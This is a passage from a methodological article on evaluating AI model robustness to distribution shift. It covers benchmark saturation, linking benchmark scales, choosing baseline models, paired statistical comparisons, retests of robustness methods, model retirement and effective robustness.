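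The scores don't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had answered wrongly at least once in four attempts. They also favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd. The 85.8% also isn't a reliable figure for text questions, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and 79 of the 136 families included an image. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text.

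Stricter scoring is worth trying before writing new items for a robustness benchmark. Four runs take four times as much compute as one, but they need no new labels. If the stricter rule still separates the models, the benchmark is more useful than its average score suggested. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that consistency rises with accuracy, and *Humanity's First Exam* shows that an average of 97% can still leave room for improvement.

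### Saturated tests as alarms

A saturated robustness test can no longer rank the best models, but it can still detect a regression, where a new version loses an ability that an earlier one had. Newer models are not better at everything. In tests by Otmakhova and colleagues, for example, DeepSeek R1 was less stable than BERT at finding names in altered texts.

A test is more sensitive to such losses when scores are high, because chance variation is small near 100%. With 500 items, the standard error of a single score is 0.6 points at 98% and 2.2 points at 50%. A three-point fall from 98% is therefore statistically significant, but the same fall from 50% could easily be chance.

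Contamination is the main danger with this use. A model that has memorised the answers may keep passing after it has lost the ability the test was meant to measure, so at least some items should be unpublished or recent. The team should also record which items each version misses, since new failures and new successes can cancel out in the total.

### Keeping a scale when tests change

Replacing a benchmark breaks the connection with older results unless some models take both tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way to use such shared models, and their method is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They predict a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

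score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The curve is S-shaped, so scores hardly change among models that are much too weak or much too strong for the benchmark.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty affects the predictions, so they had to fix a zero point. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. The ECI uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

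On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. Suppose a harder test replaces WinoGrande, and GPT-4 scores 31% and GPT-5 scores 79%. Fitting the formula to these two scores gives the new test a slope of about 2 and a difficulty of about 2. If a later model takes only the new test and scores 60%, its capability is about 2.2, which corresponds to 90% on WinoGrande.

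Without shared models, this calculation is impossible, because adding the same number to the new test's difficulty and to the capability of every model that took it would not change any predicted score. Two shared models are the minimum for estimating a slope and a difficulty, but they leave no data for checking the fit, so it is better to have several with a wide range of ability. Ho and colleagues used only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

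The shared runs also need to happen before the old test saturates. On WinoGrande's curve, a rise from 83% to 84% corresponds to 0.07 units of capability, but a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.70. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so near the ceiling one percentage point of noise can look like more than a year of progress.

### Why one capability scale can't measure robustness

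The ECI seems dependable as a summary of general capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with an index built from a different set of benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. The ECI is less dependable for specialised models, such as fine-tuned sentiment classifiers. Gringras and Salahshoor quote a warning from Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, that narrow models can get low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

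Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture every skill. Their formula predicted scores that were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high for several Claude models on GeoBench, which combines images and text. They also note that many of the underlying scores come from outside sources that ran models in different ways, and that the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

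If one treats the in-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets as two benchmarks, the formula predicts both scores from the same capability, so it predicts the same gap between them for any two models of equal capability. If one model actually copes better with the shift, the formula treats the difference that a robustness study is meant to measure as an error in the fit.

The formula also shows that saturation alone can shrink a gap. Suppose both test sets have a slope of 2, and the OOD set is harder by 0.5 units. A model whose capability is 0.5 above the difficulty of the ID set scores 73% on it and 50% on the OOD set, a gap of 23 points. A model whose capability is 2.5 above it scores 99% and 98%, a gap of 1 point, although the OOD set is still harder by 0.5 units. A small gap between two high scores, the criterion in the 90% and 3-point rule of Gupta and colleagues, may therefore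 show only that both tests have become easy.

The linking method can still help if a team puts old and new ID tests on one scale and old and new OOD tests on another, using the same shared models for both. The team could then see whether a model does better on the OOD scale than other models with the same ID capability. This assumes that the OOD tests measure similar shifts. Robustness to typos and robustness to unfamiliar topics, for example, may not belong on one scale.

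### Too few shared benchmarks

Published scores rarely overlap enough to link tests in this way. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 were among the few in wide use.

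These figures count only the tests that companies publicize, and companies surely run others. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the technical documents where further results often appear. But outsiders can link only the scores they can see. The widely shared benchmarks also mostly test mathematics, reasoning and programming, so their scores are little help in judging robustness to distribution shifts. Someone who replaces a robustness benchmark should therefore budget for running the shared models themselves.

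### Criteria for retirement

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators write down, at the design stage, how they will revise, expand or retire the benchmark once it can no longer separate frontier models. They also want leaderboards to publish confidence intervals and the spread among the top systems, so that users could see a benchmark approaching saturation. Akhtar and Reuel add that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable, because officials often can't update them as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

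Separation among frontier models is too narrow a criterion for deciding whether to keep a robustness benchmark. Creators who relied on it alone would retire a test that still separates the small models many people use, and would keep one whose distribution shift has disappeared. It would be better to specify which models the benchmark is meant to compare, the smallest difference in robustness gap that matters, and a date for the next check against current training data. If the test can no longer detect a difference of that size, even with corrected labels and repeated runs, its creators could move it to regression testing. If the shift has disappeared, they should withdraw the test as evidence of robustness at once, even if its scores still separate models.

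Readers can interpret older papers only if a retired benchmark's items, labels and scoring code stay available, along with the answers from models tested on both that benchmark and its replacement. The benchmark's page should say why it was retired, because saturation, mislabelling and leakage into training data raise different doubts about the results already published.

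## Choosing the comparison models and testing whether a method still helps

Once a team has a benchmark worth using, it should list the questions the study has to answer and include a model only if it helps to answer one of them. Many papers instead reuse the models from the last comparable study and add a recent one. The resulting table usually shows that scores went up, but it can't show what caused the increase.

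### A model for each question

The anchor model is an older model with fixed, downloadable weights that researchers rerun in every study to link it to earlier and later ones. If the model's score on an unchanged test differs from last time, the code or the scoring has probably changed, and the team can look for the cause before comparing anything else.

Testing a current open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, shows whether a finding extends beyond the anchor. The team can also fine-tune this model and read the probabilities it assigns to each answer, which many closed models don't allow. Testing a current frontier model shows whether the best available systems still have the problem.

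The other models come in pairs, because their purpose is to explain a difference.

| What the pair tests | Example | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Size | OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3 32B | Training settings |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen3-8B before and after tuning | How well each model handles a prompt without solved examples |
| Release date | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | Training data, training methods and, slightly, size |

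Base models give a cleaner test of the effect of size, since developers sometimes tune a small model on a larger one's outputs. To test the effect of instruction tuning, the base and tuned models need the same sampling and the same solved examples. Matching these nearly closed the wide gaps that Munjal and colleagues found on GSM8K. The two Qwen models can show whether the developer's later model does better at about the same size, but any difference could come from anything that changed between them.

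BERT and a current chat model differ in all three respects, in their training text, and in whether researchers fine-tune or prompt them. If the chat model is more robust, any of these differences could be the reason.

Such a comparison can still show which model is stronger. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on SNLI, an entailment dataset, and tested them on eleven other test sets. DeBERTa-large, an encoder like BERT, was trained on all 550,000 SNLI examples. It scored 93.1% on SNLI and averaged 48.4% on the six hardest sets. GPT-4o-mini was trained on only 10,000 examples, and it scored 92.5% on SNLI and averaged 59.6% on the same six sets.

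Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer appropriate baselines for measuring robustness. They classed a test set as hard if GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. This put that model at a disadvantage, so its lead is believable. But they acknowledge that size, pretraining and later development could all contribute to the lead, and that the closed models may have seen the test sets. Their advice is useful for choosing a strong baseline, but not for finding out why one model is more robust than another.

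### Suitable models in December 2026

Llama 3.1 8B is a good anchor for studies that prompt their models. It runs on a single GPU, and results for it are already available from Otmakhova and colleagues and from two comparisons of prompt-robustness methods. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were by far the most common open-weight sizes, and at 8 billion the usual choice was Llama 3 or 3.1. A widely used anchor has more published results to compare with. For fine-tuned classifiers, BERT-base has the longest record, and DeBERTa-v3 is a stronger starting point.

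Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B are suitable current open-weight models. The frontier candidates are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Testing one frontier model is enough to check whether a failure still exists, but a claim about frontier models in general requires testing models from at least two companies. Researchers have often neglected this. Dong and colleagues found that 95% of the papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic included an OpenAI model.

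One model can have several roles. Llama 3.1 8B comes in base and instruction-tuned versions, which form a pair for comparing tuning, and the same family includes a 70B model, which forms a second pair for comparing size. Adding Qwen3.8-27B and one frontier model to these three makes a set of five that covers every factor except release date. However, both pairs date from 2024, and instruction tuning may have different effects now.

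The team should keep its own copy of the anchor. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is a self-audit of a study that ran 15 models through an online service. The service retired ten of them in June and July 2026, including Gemma 3 12B, the anchor for one of the study's comparisons. Google has published Gemma 3's weights, so a local copy would have kept at least that model available.

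An anchor also needs room to improve and to get worse. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of prompt optimization, describes a pilot test for this. The researchers chose a main model that made errors on both classes under the starting prompt, so a new prompt could shift its answers in either direction.

### Four scores for one method

Researchers often want to know whether a method that made an older model more robust also helps a newer one. To find out, they need four scores, one for each model with and without the method. In the following invented example, each of the four conditions has its own set of 1,000 test items.

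| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the method | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy with the method | 78% | 91% |
| Gain in points | 8 | 1 |
| Share of errors removed | 27% | 10% |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.42 | 0.12 |

The last two rows come from these formulas, where p is accuracy as a fraction:

share of errors removed = (p with − p without) / (1 − p without)

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

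The gain in percentage points measures how many mistakes the method prevents: 80 per 1,000 requests for the old model and 10 for the new one. But the new model made only 100 mistakes per 1,000 without the method, so an 8-point gain would have removed 80% of them. The share of errors removed accounts for this difference in starting error rates. Log-odds are useful for checking whether the method has the same underlying effect on both models. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, a fixed increase in capability adds the same amount to a model's log-odds on a given test, wherever the model starts.

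The gain is smaller for the new model on every measure, but chance also affects the scores. For separate sets of n items:

standard error of a gain = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

For the new model, this is about 1.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.6. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method still helps. If the method had raised the new model's log-odds by the same 0.42, accuracy would have reached 93.2%, a gain of 3.2 points, which is inside the interval.

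The two gains differ by 7 points, with a standard error of about 2.4, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In log-odds, however, the difference is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.18, which could be due to chance, as could the difference in the share of errors removed. These results support the claim that the method prevents fewer mistakes on the new model, but not the claim that its underlying effect has weakened.

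Published gains also need to be converted from accuracy points to the share of errors removed. Stacey and colleagues list an early method that raised an LSTM's accuracy on MNLI by 1.4 points, from 45.9%, and one of their own that raised GPT-4o-mini's by 1.2 points, from 86.9%. The first method removed 2.5% of the model's errors and the second removed 9.3%.

### Using the same items in every condition

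Using the same items in both conditions reduces the role of chance, because a model tends to miss many of the same ones with or without the method:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

A and B are the results on one item in the two conditions. The covariance is positive when they tend to be right on the same items. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard error depends on how many items the method fixes (f) and how many it breaks (b):

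standard error of the gain = √[f + b − (f − b)² / n] / n

Suppose the method fixes 12 of the new model's 1,000 answers and breaks 2. The gain is still 1 point, but its standard error drops from 1.3 to 0.37 points, which makes it statistically significant. If the method instead fixes 50 answers and breaks 40, the standard error is 0.95 points and the gain is not significant. To compare the gains of two models, the team should give both models the same items and, for each item, subtract the method's effect on one model from its effect on the other.

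*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance. It also recommends grouping related items, such as several questions about one passage, when calculating the standard error. This matters in robustness tests, where ten altered versions of one question give less information than ten unrelated questions.

A model can also answer the same question differently on different attempts. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that this variation usually exceeded the variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models that score around 50% have to differ by about 11 points before an unpaired comparison can distinguish them. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. But repeated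 answers can't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of questions.

With fine-tuned models, the team also has to repeat the training. Stacey and colleagues tested a method that chooses training examples on which the model is uncertain. With five training runs per condition, it raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the hard sets by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. They found a significant gain with 20 runs.

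### Retests of prompt-robustness methods

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared five methods for keeping accuracy steady when a prompt's layout changes, for instance when a colon becomes a dash. They used 52 tasks and eight open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, they measured the spread, which is accuracy with the best of ten layouts minus accuracy with the worst. The control was a prompt with two solved examples.

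| Method | How it works | Models on which it reliably reduced the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Corrects for the model's average preference for each answer | 6 of 8 |
| Template ensembles | Averages answer probabilities over several layouts | 4 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on varied layouts | Trains a small set of added weights | 1 of 8 |

Batch calibration also raised average accuracy on all eight models. But it assumes that answers are fairly evenly distributed, and its performance fell most when 90% of the items belonged to one class. Fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy but did little for the spread, and adding a penalty for inconsistent answers made both worse. The fifth method penalised answers that changed when random words in the input changed, and its predictions ranked last in quality.

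The team then tried GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks, which was all they could afford. Batch calibration needs answer probabilities, which closed models don't always provide, so they used a version of template ensembles that takes a majority vote over the answers from several layouts.

| Model | Accuracy with the control prompt (%) | Spread with the control prompt (points) | Spread with majority vote (points) |
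|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 16.1 | not reported |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 19.0 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

The larger models were much steadier, and accuracy alone can't explain this, because GPT-4.1 was only 2 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Voting removed about 40% of the larger models' remaining spread, which is less than 2 points on average, and required several model calls per answer. On a few tasks, though, the spread before voting was 8 to 10 points.

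These results don't show whether any method has become less useful. Seleznyov and colleagues did not test the most successful small-model method on the large models, and they report no voting results for the small models. Running the vote on Llama 3.1 8B would have supplied the missing comparison.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, ran the same training strategies on four base models, training them on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 datasets with other kinds of tasks. The table compares training on one prompt wording per dataset with training on a shuffled mix of wordings. Each score is for the wording on which the model did worst, and measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

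| Model | One wording | Many wordings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.308 | 0.406 | +0.098 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.210 | 0.310 | +0.100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.416 | 0.485 | +0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.519 | 0.458 | −0.061 |

Training on varied wordings helped three models and hurt the one that had started with the highest score. Extra training alone did not explain the gains of the two small models, which did worse after five passes through the one-wording data than after training on varied wordings. Model size may not explain the smaller benefit at 8 billion parameters, because the researchers fully fine-tuned the small models but trained only a set of added weights for the large ones.

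Two more elaborate methods penalize a model during training when its internal states or answers differ between wordings. They mostly did no better than training on varied wordings alone. Whatever the method, a gap of 40% to 57% remained between the best and worst wordings.

Alternatives that take less compute may work better on newer or stronger models. With four solved examples in the prompt and no training, Qwen3-8B had an average score of 0.660, compared with 0.634 after training on one wording and 0.668 after training on many. For Llama 3.2 1B, the scores were 0.192, 0.479 and 0.531, in the same order. A retest that used only the original control would not show this change.

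Whether a method appears to work can also depend on the measure. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) developed two methods for combining conflicting training updates from different prompt wordings. On fully fine-tuned models, these methods nearly halved the variation in results on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. The other training methods raised average performance but did not reliably reduce that variation.

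### Retests of methods against spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. In Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark, waterbirds in the training photographs nearly always appear against water, so models often misclassify waterbirds shown on land. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

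Researchers in this field often test new methods on older models first. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests its method on ResNet-50 and BERT, following earlier work. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses the same two models but adds others in an appendix.

Gains from such methods have tended to shrink on stronger models. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) describes training data with fewer spurious patterns. Training on this data raised scores by an average of 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base, 1.2 for RoBERTa-large and 1.1 for ALBERT-xxlarge. *UNMASK* (2026) compares several methods on MNLI, where the hardest group consists of neutral items containing a negation. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

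| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1 | 71.3 |
| SCER, one of the best methods on both models | 73.9 | 77.0 |
| DFR, which retrains only the output layer | 37.9 | 70.9 |
| LEACE | 35.2 | 71.3 |

SCER's gain was about 12 points on BERT and 6 on RoBERTa, but the group has only 87 items. If the four scores were independent, the difference between the gains would have a standard error of nearly 10 points, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The results for DFR and LEACE are harder to attribute to chance. Both methods lowered BERT's score by more than 24 points and left RoBERTa's almost unchanged, so a study of BERT alone would have made them look harmful in general.

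A newer model without a robustness method can also outperform older models with one. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, beat all earlier robustness methods on a test with misleading backgrounds. The same network design pretrained on ImageNet did not, so the design can't explain the result. The paper attributes the result to DINOv2's self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels, but DINOv2 also learned from different images, which could have contributed.

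In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) tested five training methods on ResNet-50, CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% across models and datasets. Because these baselines differ so much, a method's gain on one model is a poor predictor of its gain on another.

Their results also show why a team has to run both conditions itself. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 51.0% to 81.2%, a gain of 30 points. The published scores they cite, from a different training setup, are 72.6% and 92.9%, a gain of 20 points. Someone who compared the new DFR score with the published baseline would have found a gain of only 9 points.

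Retraining may not be the best remedy if the aim is reliable uncertainty estimates. Octadion and colleagues had each model return a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. With a single threshold for all groups, the worst group's rate of containing the right label varied by up to 36 points between training methods. Separate thresholds for each group cut this variation to at most 2.4 points without retraining.

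A retest on one benchmark may not show whether a method still helps, even with several models. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. They recommend using the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference-learning methods in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* and found that none of the three was best on every task.

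### Small budgets and closed models

If money is short, the team should first run the new model without the method. If the failure has disappeared, testing the method is no longer urgent. If the failure remains, testing a current open-weight model with and without the method is more useful than adding a single score from a frontier model.

Pairing also saves money by reducing the number of items a team has to run. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 90% to 93%, a team needs about 1,350 separate items per condition. If both conditions use the same items and the method changes 8% of the results, about 700 items are enough. The team should draw them at random from the full test. Choosing items that the old model failed would make the method look better on that model, since some of those failures were due to chance.

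Access limits which methods a team can try on a closed model. The team can always change the prompt or combine several answers. Calibration requires answer probabilities, and most training methods require control over training that companies don't offer, even when they sell fine-tuning as a service. A method that changes the training procedure therefore has to be tested on a current open-weight model, and the paper should limit its conclusion to open-weight models.

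Researchers can sometimes change the training data. Stacey and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 examples cost about $5. They replaced some of the examples with longer, more complex ones written by a language model. On the six hard sets, this raised GPT-4o-mini's average score by 1.3 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 2.8, but lowered Command R's by 1.2. Gemini had the highest starting score and gained the most, so gains don't always shrink as models improve. Command R's result is less comparable because its new examples came from GPT-4o-mini, while the other two models generated their own.

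Gemini improved with the new examples but still scored lower on the hard sets than it did without fine-tuning. It averaged 76.9% with prompting alone, 65.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 68.7% after fine-tuning with the new examples. Fine-tuning did raise its SNLI score by about 10 points, so whether to fine-tune depends on the data the model will be used on. Readers would not see this tradeoff if a paper compared only the two fine-tuned versions.

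### When a comparison model has been withdrawn

Companies retire closed models quickly. Dong and colleagues found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, the companies had shut down at least one of the closed models used in 34.3% of these papers, and every one used in 1,348 papers. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to shut down on 23 October, so the share is probably higher now. Google shut down the Gemini 2.0 Flash family on 1 June, so nobody can rerun the Gemini experiments by Stacey and colleagues.

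*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) reports that 41.6% of 8,931 model mentions in biomedical papers were of models with a confirmed retirement date within two years of publication. A researcher who chooses a closed model should therefore assume that a follow-up study won't be able to use it.

Dong and colleagues recommend that authors release the model's raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report its baseline score, or state that exact replication will be impossible. Releasing outputs and testing a substitute are both worthwhile. Saved outputs allow an item-by-item comparison with any later model on the same test, but they can't show how the retired closed model would have handled new items or a new method. Researchers can run new tests on a substitute, but the results apply only to that substitute. If a method adds 8 points to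 the closed model's score and 5 to the substitute's, later studies that use the substitute should compare their gains with the 5.

If a comparison model is no longer available and nobody saved its answers, its published score is still a historical result, but it can't serve as the control in a new experiment because the items, prompts or scoring may differ.

### When an older baseline is enough

An older model can be the only baseline if the conclusion is about that model. It is also enough for reproducing a published result, or for showing that a method can work at all before anyone pays for larger tests. Stacey and colleagues accept encoders in studies that consider only in-distribution performance.

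Dong and colleagues advise reviewers to request a larger or paid model only if they can show that evaluating the claim requires it. A paper that claims to make BERT less sensitive to negation doesn't need experiments on a frontier model. But if the abstract says the method makes language models more robust, a reviewer can fairly ask for a test on at least one current model, and an open-weight model is often enough.

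## Comparing models that were trained on different data

Comparing one model with and without a method holds its original training data constant. Two models from different companies or generations usually differ in both training data and in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and either difference can be mistaken for a difference in robustness.

A higher out-of-distribution (OOD) score may only mean that a model is better at the task in general. The robustness gap doesn't solve this problem, because it also depends on accuracy. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted a curve to the scores of ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected in nearly the same way. Their curve gives these predictions:

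| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 66.4 | 13.6 |
| 90 | 79.5 | 10.5 |
| 95 | 87.8 | 7.2 |

An ordinary model with 95% accuracy therefore has about half the gap of one with 80%, without any special ability to handle the shift.

### Calculating effective robustness

Effective robustness removes the influence of ID accuracy by comparing a model with ordinary models that have the same ID score. The calculation has four steps:

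1. Convert each accuracy to its log-odds, also called the logit. An accuracy of 90% becomes ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20.
2. Fit a straight line to the ordinary models: logit(OOD) = a × logit(ID) + b. For the CIFAR tests, a is 0.83 and b is −0.47.
3. Put the new model's ID accuracy into the line and convert the result back to an accuracy, using p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). For a model with 90% ID accuracy, the line gives 1.35, which is 79.5%.
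4. Subtract the prediction from the model's actual OOD accuracy. The remainder is its effective robustness.

The logit scale spreads out high scores, where each extra point removes a larger share of the remaining errors. On the CIFAR tests, a straight line accounts for 98.1% of the variation in plain accuracy and 99.8% when accuracy is converted to the logit scale.

In the example from Taori and colleagues, the classifier that falls from 80% to 75% would have an effective robustness of +8.6 points relative to the CIFAR line, and the one that falls from 90% to 76% would have −3.5 points.

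A model can gain effective robustness and still get worse on shifted data if its ID accuracy falls further than its OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, a model's OOD accuracy with a method minus its accuracy without it. They consider a method useful only if both measures are positive.

### Few models above the line in 2020

Taori and colleagues fitted their reference lines to 78 standard ImageNet classifiers and compared the rest of their 204 models with those lines. The others included 86 models that used a technique meant to make them robust and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains.

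On ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original ImageNet test with new photographs, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy almost perfectly. Most of the robustness techniques left models on the line. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on extra data, and even they were only slightly above the line. One model trained on 11,000 classes of images was 2.1 points above it, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it, but another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.2 points below it.

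The result was different for video frames, where Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst of several nearly identical frames. On one such test, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Although they lost less accuracy from frame to frame, they classified the worst frames less accurately than an ordinary ResNet-50.

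These results date from 2020 and cover models trained mostly on ImageNet. Researchers also can't safely use the fitted lines to judge a much more accurate model, because there is no evidence that the trend stays linear beyond the scores used to fit them.

### How the ID test changes the answer

Suppose a new model scores 75% on an OOD test, and its evaluators can choose between two ID tests. Each ID test has its own reference line, fitted to the same ordinary models.

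| | ID test A | ID test B |
|---|---|---|
| The new model's ID accuracy | 80% | 88% |
| Reference line | logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 0.6 | logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 0.9 |
| Predicted OOD accuracy | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| Effective robustness | 6.3 points | 0.1 points |

The new model looks unusually robust with test A but ordinary with test B. This could happen if its training data resemble test B more than test A.

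With 1,000 items in each test, chance variation gives the 6.3-point surplus a 95% interval of about 2 to 10.6 points, even if the line is exact. Larger tests would narrow that interval, but they would not show which ID test is the right one.

Shi and colleagues found this conflict in real models. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned photographs. The OOD test was always ImageNetV2. The line for the YFCC models was above the line for the ImageNet models at nearly all accuracies when the ID test came from ImageNet, but mostly below it when the ID test came from YFCC.

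Both groups looked more robust on the ID test that did not match their training data. A model does relatively badly on an unfamiliar ID test, so the line predicts a low OOD score, and the model's actual score is well above that. Earlier studies had used only ImageNet as the ID test, which made CLIP look more robust.

### Fitting a plane to two ID tests

Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict the OOD score from both ID scores at once:

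logit(OOD) = w₁ × logit(ID₁) + w₂ × logit(ID₂) + b

The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each ID test counts. With two predictors, the reference line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is still actual minus predicted OOD accuracy.

To fit a plane, the team needed models with many different combinations of the two ID scores, so it trained models on 5% to 50% of each collection and on mixtures of the two. YFCC and LAION had no class labels, so the team matched captions or tags to ImageNet's class names and kept only the images that matched a single class. This gave test sets of 22,550 images for YFCC and 20,400 for LAION, with labels that nobody had checked by hand.

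The second ID test made predictions much better on some OOD tests for 107 models trained on ImageNet, a 15-million-image sample of LAION, or a mixture of the two. The predictions are judged by R², the share of variation that the fit accounts for.

| OOD test | R² with one ID test | R² with two | Average error with one (points) | Average error with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
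| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 0.849 | 0.906 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The LAION models' average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points with one ID test set to 0.00 with two. In a separate comparison, the YFCC models' average fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The same pattern appeared when comparing CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, so it does not depend on CLIP.

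The 0.00 is partly to be expected, because the LAION models were among those used to fit the plane, and the fitting procedure keeps the average error across all the models close to zero. A better check is to apply the plane to models that were not used to fit it. For CLIP models that another team had trained on the full LAION-400M, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, so most of CLIP's apparent advantage disappeared. Some remained on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, where the models had a surplus of 7.5 points, but they had small deficits on sketches and ObjectNet.

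Despite this result, CLIP may still be better than an ImageNet classifier at recognising sketches. The sketches in LAION may help a model on both the LAION test and ImageNet-Sketch, and the plane treats that benefit as expected performance. Comparing a model with the plane therefore shows whether it does better than expected from its training data, while someone choosing a model for sketches needs the OOD score itself. The 30-point surplus that CLIP kept on sketches in the 2023 pruning experiment was measured against a line for ImageNet models, so it includes any benefit of learning from web images.

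### Whether both tests are in-distribution

One objection to the plane is that neither ID test is truly ID for every model. For a model trained only on ImageNet, the YFCC score is arguably an OOD score. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the tests only have to be relatively close to all the training data. Photographs in ImageNet, YFCC and LAION resemble one another much more than they resemble sketches.

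The reply is convincing for ImageNet-Sketch but weak for ImageNetV2. Researchers made ImageNetV2 by repeating ImageNet's procedure, so it is probably closer to ImageNet than YFCC is. The plane still predicts ImageNetV2 scores very well, but "ID" and "OOD" mean little in that comparison. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that sketches may be less OOD for a model trained on web images, and that they did not study how the difference between the two ID tests affects the result.

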